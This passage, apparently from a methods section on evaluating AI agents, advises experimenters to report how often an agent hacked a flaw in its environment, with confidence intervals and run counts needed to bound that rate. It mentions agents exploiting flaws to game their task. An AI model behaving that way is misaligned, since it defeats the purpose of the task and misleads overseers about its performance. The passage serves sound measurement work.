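Experimenters should also report the share of runs in which the agent hacked, with a confidence interval. If the agent hacks in none of ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 10%, they would need 29 runs without a hack, and in every one the agent would need to have learned to run fast enough to find the flaw.
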